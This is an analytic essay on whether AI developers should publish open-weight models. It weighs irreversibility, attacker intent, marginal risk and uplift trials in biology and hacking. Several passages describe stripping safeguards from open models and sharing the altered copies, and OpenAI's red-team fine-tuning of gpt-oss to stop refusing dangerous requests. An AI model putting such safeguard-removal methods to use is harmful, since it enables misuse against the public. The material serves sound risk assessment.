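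For deliberate misuse, the 10% chance of disaster depends on both whether the model could enable one and whether somebody would try. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model could help a skilled team cause the disaster and a 20% chance that such a team would try. The combined chance is still 10%, so releasing now is still worth 5. A year of testing would reveal only what the model can do. If it turned out to be harmless, the developer would publish it and gain 10. If it turned out to be capable, publishing would be worth 10 − 10 = 0, the same as keeping it closed. Waiting is therefore worth half of 10, or 5, the same as releasing now.

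A developer that ignored intent and treated the attempt as certain would value immediate release at 20 − 75 = −55 and conclude that waiting was better by 60 units, when in fact waiting had no advantage. Irreversibility and the attacker's skill are the same in both calculations.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) also separates permanence from misuse. Its measure of a policy's value adds up the benefits over time, subtracts the harms, and then subtracts a one-time amount for losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights. Ordinary misuse by opportunists belongs with the harms. A developer could be sure that the one-time amount was large without knowing how many opportunists there were.

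Evidence about intent is less reassuring when a release is permanent. Published weights last for years, so the developer has to consider everyone who might ever obtain a copy as well as current users. These people's objectives can also change, as Smith warned that a country's could. The developer therefore has good reason to use a higher estimate of hostile intent than today's users would suggest, but little reason to assume that an attack is certain.

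### What reduces the value of waiting

Sometimes the only way to learn about an action is to take it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to be worth extracting. If a developer could discover a model's dangers only by publishing its weights, the case for waiting would be much weaker. But Fisher and Hanemann thought dependent learning was less common than it seemed, because researchers can often study an action's consequences separately. This is largely true of releasing weights. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to a model one of the two most important techniques for managing these risks, and a developer can arrange one without publishing the weights. An audit will still miss some of what thousands of users would find.

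Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They study a regulator that knows less than the company it regulates and cannot be sure of the company's motives. The regulator gets the best guarantee against a bad outcome by capping how far the company can scale up its technology at each date and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. This works well for a closed service, which can grow gradually, but badly for published weights. Although a company can widen access in stages before publication, it cannot publish the weights themselves gradually.

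They also point out that waiting gives people time to make a technology less harmful, for example through safety research or new laws. So waiting a year could be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing in that time. In the original example, such a wait would be better than releasing now only if preparations during the year cut the chance of disaster from 10% to below about 3.3%.

Withholding a model can also cause permanent losses. The OECD describes the same difficulty in climate policy, where governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they could never recover, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible. If a withheld model would have helped a hospital prevent an attack or a laboratory find a treatment sooner, publishing it a year later will not help the patients who died in the meantime. Closed models also carry risks, and Commey lists a break-in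 at the provider, political capture and the failure of a service many people depend on.

Commey first assumes that these losses from control are zero, then varies them along with a dozen other invented inputs. Keeping a model under control is the best policy in 25.8% of cases where these losses are in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% where they are in the highest. The percentages depend heavily on the ranges he chose and are not estimates of how often control is right. They do show that counting irreversible losses only from release biases the result toward control.

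The expected loss from releasing a model also falls as better models appear, because most users move on and defenders have time to fix the software flaws the old model could find. But it doesn't fall equally for every danger. The old model remains as capable as on the day the developer published it, and its help with a biological weapon would still be dangerous even if a newer model could give better help.

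The most serious problem for the argument is probably that somebody else may publish an equivalent model. Suppose that in the original example a rival might do so at the end of the year without checking for danger. If the rival did, the public would get the second year's benefit and the full risk, whatever the first developer had learned. That outcome is worth −5 on average. If its chance is more than about 29%, waiting is worse than releasing now.

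Commey has a formula for a related case, in which the developer first gives a model to selected defenders and publishes it later. He assumes that the defenders finish installing their protections at an average rate of μ a year, and that sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the model at a rate of λ. The chance that the defenders finish before the attackers succeed and before a public release at time τ is:

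μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders take two years on average to get ready and attackers take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Extending it forever hardly helps, because attackers will usually find a substitute long before defenders are ready. Since open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones, a developer should not assume that delaying release by a year provides a full year of protection.

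### When the most optimistic developer decides

How much a developer should trust its own judgment also depends on whether there are other developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who could each take the same step, all want what is best for everyone, and disagree about whether the step is a good idea. If they each act on their own judgment, one person is enough to take the step, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The problem is worse when nobody can undo the step.

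One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when no one is biased or selfish. In the model, each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single person will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N, or about 50% for four people and 82% for ten.

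Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should ask what the step would be worth if their own estimate were the highest in the group. In one version of their model, two people should act only if their estimates exceed 0.54 standard deviations, and four people only if theirs exceed 1. So if several companies have built similar AI models and kept them closed, a developer about to publish the first one should treat their restraint as evidence against publishing. This evidence is weaker than in Bostrom's model because the other companies may have kept their models closed to make money. Bostrom's model also assumes independent errors, but companies that rely on the same tests tend to make the same mistakes.

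The group could also take a vote or defer to existing laws. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines the following February. National laws are less help with something that crosses borders. Bostrom and colleagues observe that such laws can recreate the problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it. Requiring everyone's consent would also be a mistake, because the most pessimistic member would then decide and the group would do too little.

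An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without general approval have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this difficulty with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. AI developers today seem to face no comparable pressure, since they can gain users and prestige by publishing.

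If a developer's competitors have all held back similar models, the developer has reason to doubt that it should release its own. Holding back achieves little, however, if a competitor is about to publish an equivalent model anyway. Several developers, each expecting another to publish, may therefore release models that all of them would have preferred to keep closed.

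## Many anonymous users, few with harmful intent

The example of a developer waiting for test results used an invented 20% chance that a skilled team would try to cause a disaster. A real developer needs its own estimate, which for published weights has to cover people the developer will never meet. The conservative often argues that among enough unknown downloaders, someone will be malicious. The critic often argues that almost everyone with the skill to cause a catastrophe has no wish to do so. Both can be right, because the conservative is thinking about the number of people and the critic about the share of them who would do harm.

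### Putting the two arguments together

Let N be the number of people able to use a model for a particular harm, m the share of them who would try, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successes is N × m × s. If attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success is about:

1 − e^(−Nms)

Suppose that one in 100,000 of these people would try and that 1% of attempts would succeed. If 10,000 people could use the model in this way, the chance of a disaster is 0.1%. If a million could, it is 9.5%. A developer might well accept the first risk to release a useful model, but not the second.

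A developer that plans only against capabilities in effect sets m to 1. It would expect 100 successful attacks from the smaller release and 10,000 from the larger, and the chance of at least one would be practically 100% for both. If its rule is to avoid releases that would probably lead to a disaster, it has to reject both, even though the smaller one is about a hundred times safer. It could still rank them by the expected number of attacks, since m is the same for both and cancels out. But it could not decide whether the smaller release was worth the risk, because its estimate of the number of attacks would be 100,000 times too high.

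In some situations m hardly matters, and nobody needs a better estimate of it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition includes an "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. In one thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs are easy to make at home. If a billion people could make one, only one in 100 million of them wanted to, and half of the attempts worked, the expected number of successes would be five and the chance of none would be under 1%. But this result depends on both N and s being high, and most real weapons are much harder to make.

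### Estimates of how many would try

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes this kind of calculation with real estimates. His report, for the research organisation GovAI, covers a single harm, in which someone working alone or in a very small group makes a virus and uses it to start an epidemic. He divides the people who could afford to try into three groups:

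| Group | People worldwide | Could make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles | Would try, per million people per year | Chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory-based PhD | 150,000 | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.35% |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Others | 200 million | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.05% |

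These figures come partly from simulations over wide ranges, so they don't multiply or add up exactly to his totals. He puts the chance of an attack at about 1% a year. He expects most attacks not to cause an epidemic, and estimates the chance of one that does at 0.15% a year, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He estimates that tens of thousands of people could already carry out an attack of this quality, but he expects roughly one attempt in a century. If all of them wanted to do it, there would be tens of thousands of attempts every year.

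The fourth column, m, is the weakest part of the estimate. Righetti estimated it from events that seemed comparable. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Only 130 involved biological agents, and individuals made 48 of those. Very few of these people were trying to start an epidemic. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed past cases for him and found about two science graduates who might have switched to an epidemic virus if they could have. Righetti treats this as two cases in 30 years, or about 0.01 per million graduates per year.

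He also compares epidemic terrorism with plots to assassinate American presidents, which he counts as 32 in 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million person-years. The 400 million figure is hard to understand. Americans have lived roughly 20 billion person-years since the Second World War, which would make the rate less than 0.002 per million. He may be counting only a small part of the population. If the lower rate is the right comparison, his estimate of m could be too high.

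The biosecurity experts and forecasters Righetti surveyed gave much higher answers, between 1 and 100 per million for biologists. He suspected that some of them had misread the question, and he used their answers only as an upper limit. His own estimate for biologists spans a hundredfold range, from 0.03 to 3 per million.

The United States has 5 to 8 homicides a year per 100,000 people. Read as a yearly rate, the invented share of one in 100,000 is not much lower than that, and it is more than 30 times Righetti's figure for biologists. It would be a very pessimistic guess about how many people want to start an epidemic.

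Scientists' experience also suggests that m is low. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on discussions among Swiss life scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. Only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse of biological material, and most thought the risk very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that molecular tools had been available for years and that research-related misuse had caused only one large incident, the anthrax letters of 2001. Their experience is weak evidence about very rare intentions, because a group of this size would probably have nothing to report even if one scientist in 10,000 were dangerous.

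Public records probably also miss many attempts. American state and local authorities don't have to report every ideological plot they stop, and they may prefer to keep some quiet. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison involved in about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it, at least 30 times the public rate. He thinks government agencies with access to private records could narrow the range for m more easily than outside researchers.

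Being unsure about m is a reason for some caution. In the example with a million able users, suppose the developer thinks m is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 100,000 or one in 10,000. The chance of disaster is then 1%, 9.5% or 63%, which averages about 25%, compared with 9.5% for the middle guess alone. A developer that uses only its best guess and ignores higher values of m will therefore underestimate the risk, sometimes by a lot.

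### Why capable people seldom try

Most terrorists want attention for a cause, or revenge on a particular enemy, rather than as many deaths as possible. A bomb or an assassination is easier and more likely to give them what they want. An infectious disease is an especially poor weapon for a group with supporters to protect, because it could spread to them too. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax and chemicals. Terrorists can also be wary of plans that nobody has tried. Even al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of the plan to use several aircraft at once in the 11 September 2001 attacks, because of its scale and complexity.

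Many people who start a long project also drop out before finishing it. Righetti counts someone as trying if they work for at least a month. He estimates from records of past plots that only 32% of these people would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. The experts he surveyed expected slightly more to last three months but only about 1% to last two years. A model that still required a year of careful laboratory work from its user would therefore help only a small share of the few people who try.

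None of these reasons applies to everyone. Someone acting alone may have no supporters to protect. Doomsday cults and some extreme environmentalists do want mass death, and a few people might choose an epidemic because it would be new and shocking. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried and failed to make biological weapons before it killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, organisation and the will to kill, so its failure shows how much of the protection came from the skill required.

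Perhaps the main disagreement is over how much of it came from s. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii*, bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limitations, and large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If that were true of people in general, we would expect more attacks from those who already have the means. The roughly 22,000 capable biologists in Righetti's figures almost never attack anyone. But biologists are not a random sample of humanity, so their good behaviour may be weak evidence of how others would use the same abilities.

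### Whether skill and malice go together

Amodei suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality, and a lot to lose. He acknowledges exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs through the post and avoided capture for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who is thought to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. He fears that AI will break the correlation by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist.

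In Righetti's table the correlation has the opposite sign. He thinks a biologist is ten times as likely as another science graduate to try to start an epidemic, and 30 times as likely as someone in the third group. This is mainly because biologists are more aware that such a weapon is possible and have a better chance of making it work, rather than because of their character. Someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months of work is more likely to start than someone who expects a 1% chance after a year.

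These views are compatible. Biologists may be less inclined than other people to kill anyone, as Amodei believes, and still make up a large share of those who consider killing with a virus. But if Righetti is right about the reasons, m is low among unskilled people partly because s is low. A model that raised their chance of success would then also lead more of them to try, so a developer that multiplied the current m by the s expected after the model's release would underestimate the danger.

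Righetti makes some allowance for this. He considers a future AI system that would enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus and would also help its users plan an attack. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and he doubles m for everyone except the biologists. The chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year. Without the doubling it would be roughly 0.6%, judging by his central figures. The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his work estimated a slightly lower chance, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

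In this scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the new people come from groups with a low m, even after he doubles it. A planner who counted only capable people would overstate the increase in risk. However, the doubling is a guess. If other graduates were less likely to try than biologists only because the task is harder for them, giving them a biologist's abilities could raise their m as much as tenfold.

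Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that malicious people may not use a tool even when it would help them. They may lack the patience, or find disease unappealing because it could infect them and doesn't suit their fantasies of violence. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people could carry one out. He still calls the lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because motives can change for any reason or none, and even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". He is right that once is enough, but how long it takes matters a great deal. If the chance of an epidemic is 1% a year, the chance over ten years is about 10%. If it is 0.01% a year, the chance over ten years is about 0.1%.

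Motives can change after a release, which is more serious when nobody can recall the weights. Righetti describes terrorism as coming in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and some evidence suggests that media coverage of shootings and suicides inspires imitators. Waves also mean that attempts are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. But the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State, even though it showed how much harm a virus could do.

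A society can also reduce m. In a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by deradicalising people. Bostrom puts more weight on preventive policing and global governance, which would mostly work by stopping attempts. An AI developer can do little about either approach and mostly has to take m as given, but a government that regulates releases has more options.

### Few strong attackers or many weak ones

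An average m for all users can hide large differences between groups. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson asked who would most likely be behind a biological attack. In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each one. Power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. They found that the attacker would still probably be a strong actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one most limits who can succeed.

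As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at each step of an attack, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. If the attack takes six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.01 for all the weak actors together and 5.3 for the strong ones. If it takes only three steps, the expected numbers are 10 and 7.3.

The chain in the model starts from intent, so it includes only people already trying to attack, and adding motive can change the result. If the strong actors in the example were a hundred times less willing to attack than the weak ones, weak actors would become the more likely culprits at five steps instead of three. A developer that considered only the most capable attackers would then prepare for the wrong people.

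Righetti's estimates follow a similar pattern. Biologists are less than 0.1% of the people he considers, yet they account for about two-thirds of the present risk. After the AI system has taught the others, most of the risk comes from people without a biology doctorate.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* applies similar reasoning to publishing dangerous research. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, scientists can share findings that are easy to discover, because those people already know them or soon will, and everyone else may benefit. If there are many unsophisticated misusers, publicising even an easy discovery can be risky. Capability tiers can help a developer tell these cases apart, but the developer also has to estimate how many hostile people are in each tier.

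Organised groups have more patience and money than a loner. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, a co-author of the risk-chain model. They complain that AI companies concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect terrorist groups and states. Righetti deliberately left groups and states out of his figures, so the figures aren't evidence against this complaint.

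### One altered copy for everyone

In Sandberg and Nelson's chain, each attacker has to get through every step personally. But with published weights, one person can remove the safeguards for everyone else. Kim (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Problem* that altered versions of existing models are already free to download.

Sharing a copy of a model with its safeguards removed can greatly increase N. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill to remove the safeguards and a million could misuse a copy without them. If nobody shared such a copy, N would be 10,000 and, with the earlier values of m and s, the chance of disaster would be 0.1%. If one person shared a copy, N would be a million and the chance would be 9.5%.

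Someone who shares an altered copy of a model doesn't have to want a disaster. If one in 1,000 of 10,000 skilled people would upload one, we'd expect ten to do it, and the chance that nobody would is less than 1 in 20,000. A developer therefore needs to estimate the share of people who would pass on an altered model separately from the share who would use one to kill. The first is probably far higher. Even if most engineers are harmless, that is no reason to think that safeguards will stay in place.

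Developers therefore have to judge an open-weight model without its safeguards, but they have much less reason to assume that every user is as capable as the most skilled one. Someone who downloads a modified model gets the modification and any extra training, but still needs a laboratory and the patience to work in one. The computing power needed to run the largest models also limits N, unless someone who has it runs the modified version for others.

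### Fraud and other common crimes

Fraud, extortion and most hacking need a separate calculation because m is much higher. These crimes are profitable, and the people who commit them don't have to accept mass murder or risk their own lives. Amodei writes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened at a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage, whereas he knows of no biological attack that used a language model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also predicts that criminals will use open models for phishing and faked images or voices, since they can remove any label marking the output as AI-generated.

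Suppose a million people could use a model for some kind of fraud, one in 1,000 would try, and each had a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is ten, and at least one is almost certain. For a crime like this, the chance of at least one success is useless as a guide to release. The developer has to estimate how many frauds would succeed and how much each would cost, and compare the total with the model's benefits. Setting m, the fraction of users who would try, to 1 would still be a serious mistake, because it would raise the expected number of successful frauds from ten to 10,000.

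Developers of closed models can learn something about m for these crimes by watching how people use their services. The accounts they catch are a minimum, since careful criminals try to avoid notice, and some may prefer an open model for that reason. Developers who publish weights can't make even this count. Developers also can't use evidence about fraud to estimate how many people would start an epidemic. They could catch a thousand people writing scam emails even if the number of would-be mass murderers were close to zero.

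### When a developer can ignore intent

A developer can sometimes decide without a precise value of m by working out the highest value it could tolerate and judging whether the true value is likely to be lower. Suppose it will accept at most a 1% chance of disaster, and 1% of attempts would succeed. With 10,000 able users, it can release the model if no more than about one in 10,000 of them would try. That threshold is higher than the yearly homicide rate in the United States, so the developer can be fairly confident that the share who would try to cause an epidemic or a comparable disaster is below it.

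With a million able users, the limit falls to about one in a million. Righetti's range for biologists, 0.03 to 3 per million each year, runs from well below this limit to well above it, even before allowing for several years of use. With this many users, the critic can't show that the release is safe by arguing that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. Holding the model back is reasonable if the harm would be large enough.

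A developer can reasonably ignore intent if the release decision would be the same for any plausible m. If a model would give no useful help even to a determined expert, the developer can publish it without asking how many such experts there are. If a model would make mass killing nearly as easy as in Bostrom's thought experiment, the developer should keep it closed however rare the motive is. Ignoring intent also does little harm when choosing what to test, because the testers play the hostile user themselves.

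Setting m to 1 misleads in the many intermediate cases, where a model would help somewhat with something that very few people want to do. It also distorts comparisons between dangers. If one model could help 100,000 people commit fraud and another could help the same number make a weapon that almost none of them would want, a developer that sets m to 1 will expect the same number of attackers from each.

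## Marginal risk and who gains most from a release

A developer that knew exactly how many people would try to misuse its model would still need to know how much the model would help them. Someone who can get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or another company's model is no more dangerous after the release than before it. The expected number of successes, N × m × s, therefore includes some attacks that would have succeeded without the release, and marginal risk is the part of that number that the release adds.

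Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this idea. Other researchers had shown, for example, that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. The framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
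2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A capability tier covers part of the first step, but an analyst who stops there hasn't yet compared anything.

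Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that these studies weren't necessarily wrong, but didn't show an increase in risk. Some of the 25 authors worked at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, but the group still judged the risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make them on an ordinary laptop or phone. They judged the risk low for finding software flaws, since attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use them too. That judgment applies to the models of early 2024 and is a poor guide to current ones, which are much better at hacking.

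They also said the framework could not settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The US government took up the idea within months. President Biden had ordered a report on open weights in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than each of three others: the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies such as search engines and smaller AI models, and the risk from weights that developers had already published. The marginal risk of a release can therefore be no larger than the smallest of these three differences, which is a demanding test for anyone who wants to restrict the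 release.

NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe models did not make it wise to publish another. It concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify holding a model back might arrive only after its release. Two years later, the government's new voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

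### Ten novices, two expert groups and one state

To see which attackers matter most to a release, a developer can divide them into classes. For each class it multiplies the number who would try, n, by the change in their chance of success, and then adds up the results:

added attacks = Σ n × (s with the model − s without it)

The chance of success, s, has to be a net figure in Smith's sense, meaning the chance of success against the defences the attacker would meet. If some attacks would do more damage than others, the developer should also multiply the figure for each class by the damage its attacks would do.

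Here is an invented case:

| Class | Number who would try | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Added successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious novices | 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.009 |
| Expert groups | 2 | 5% | 8% | 0.06 |
| State programme | 1 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A planner who ranks attackers by capability will start with the state programme, which accounts for 0.9 of the 1.07 successful attacks expected after the release. But it accounts for none of the 0.069 that the release adds, so withholding the model would not reduce the danger from the state. This assumes that the state gains nothing from the model, and a less capable state might gain something.

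Ranking by proportional improvement is also misleading. The novices become ten times as likely to succeed and the experts only 1.6 times as likely, but the experts contribute most of the added risk because they had a realistic chance to begin with. The ranking also depends on how many attackers are in each class. With 67 malicious novices instead of ten, the novices would contribute slightly more added risk than the experts. So for each class, a developer needs to know how many would try, how likely they are to succeed now (which a tier roughly indicates), and how likely they would be to succeed with the model.

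The formula assumes that the release doesn't change how many people try. If better odds led another ten novices to try, the novices' contribution would be 20 × 0.1% − 10 × 0.01%, or 0.019, which is about twice the figure in the table.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which covers Google DeepMind's models, already distinguishes between the most capable attackers and those who would gain most. It defines a danger level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google recommends only the second of RAND's five security levels for such a model, because the people who would gain most are unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing the weights. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this reasoning but raises the recommendation to "2+",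 which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

Google offers this as a judgment and cites no data for it. If it is right, the attackers able to steal a closed model would gain less from it than the people its security keeps out. Publishing the weights gives the model to both groups. For this kind of weapon, publication could therefore add more risk than theft by a foreign intelligence agency that keeps the copy to itself.

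### Trials with people

The changes in the table are made up. Researchers try to measure real ones with uplift trials, in which some people work on a task with an AI model and others with only the internet.

Early trials found that AI models gave participants little advantage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage that was not statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, teams with a model wrote attack plans that were no more viable than those of teams without one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another null result, from a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts. In a 2025 trial, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

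Two studies from 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. (The lead author is not the Zhang who devised the attacker profiles.) Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. The tasks came from eight sets of computer-based biology problems, and some took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models at once.

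Novices with help from AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had used the internet but no AI. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with AI or with only the internet. Righetti, whose figures on would-be bioterrorists appeared earlier, was one of the senior authors. Over eight weeks, the novices had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together stand in for making a virus. They worked alone and had the supplies they needed but no instructions.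 The AI companies' safety filters were switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Cell culture came closest to significance, at 68.8% against 55.3%. People with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

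Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so their results probably differ because the tasks did. Answering hard questions is one part of making a weapon, and a person who knows the answer may still fail in the laboratory. Multiplying a novice's chance of a successful attack by 4.16 would therefore be a mistake. The laboratory trial already includes the benefit of better answers, since its participants had to look everything up themselves, and it found a much smaller effect on finished work. It is the better guide to s for the tasks it covers, but it doesn't cover everything an attacker would have to do, and AI might help more with planning.

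This disagreement matters little in the invented case. Raising the novices' chance of success by a factor of 1.4 would add 0.0004 attacks, and a factor of 4.16 would add about 0.003, compared with 0.06 from the expert groups. Most of the trials have recruited novices, perhaps because they are easy to find and because safety policies often refer to them. If expert groups are the main source of added risk, researchers have been testing the wrong people, or at least too few experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, so it would be sensible to test them next.

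Developers have also begun running trials that compare models. Before releasing Beam, its developer asked twenty novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi scored zero, so the whole gap comes from three people. The report acknowledges that individual submissions can greatly change the averages. Because nobody worked without AI, the trial also can't show whether either model is better than a search engine.

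### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

The fullest public example of weighing marginal risk in a release decision is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reasoned that testing only the released model would miss what attackers could turn it into. They therefore trained copies of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained those copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

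That is a capability-only profile, and it is useful here because one such team could share its altered copy with everyone. OpenAI compared the altered copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own closed model o3, all of which people could already use.

In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower on OpenAI's other tests. It was roughly level with Kimi K2 on the know-how test and slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, though still worse than human experts. On a new test of troubleshooting experiments, it was clearly better than all three open-weight rivals. In separate tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it was about as good as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

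The hacking results were more reassuring. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could break through any of the simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated the altered model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level puzzles. They thought so many attempts would deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system, but perhaps not one privately searching public code for flaws.

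OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its own threshold for serious danger in both fields. It concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not significantly advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave extra training only to its own model. With the same training, the others might have caught up. The comparison may also understate what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI used limited training data and fairly simple software tools and so may not have gotten the most out of the model. A larger limitation is that the study measured models, not people. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of 3 to 5 points on a biology test into a change in someone's chance of making a weapon. OpenAI also didn't estimate how many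 people would try.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call the approach sensible on its face but object that OpenAI was working toward a target that kept changing, used internal standards and answered to no outside body. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without any comparable study.

### Small steps

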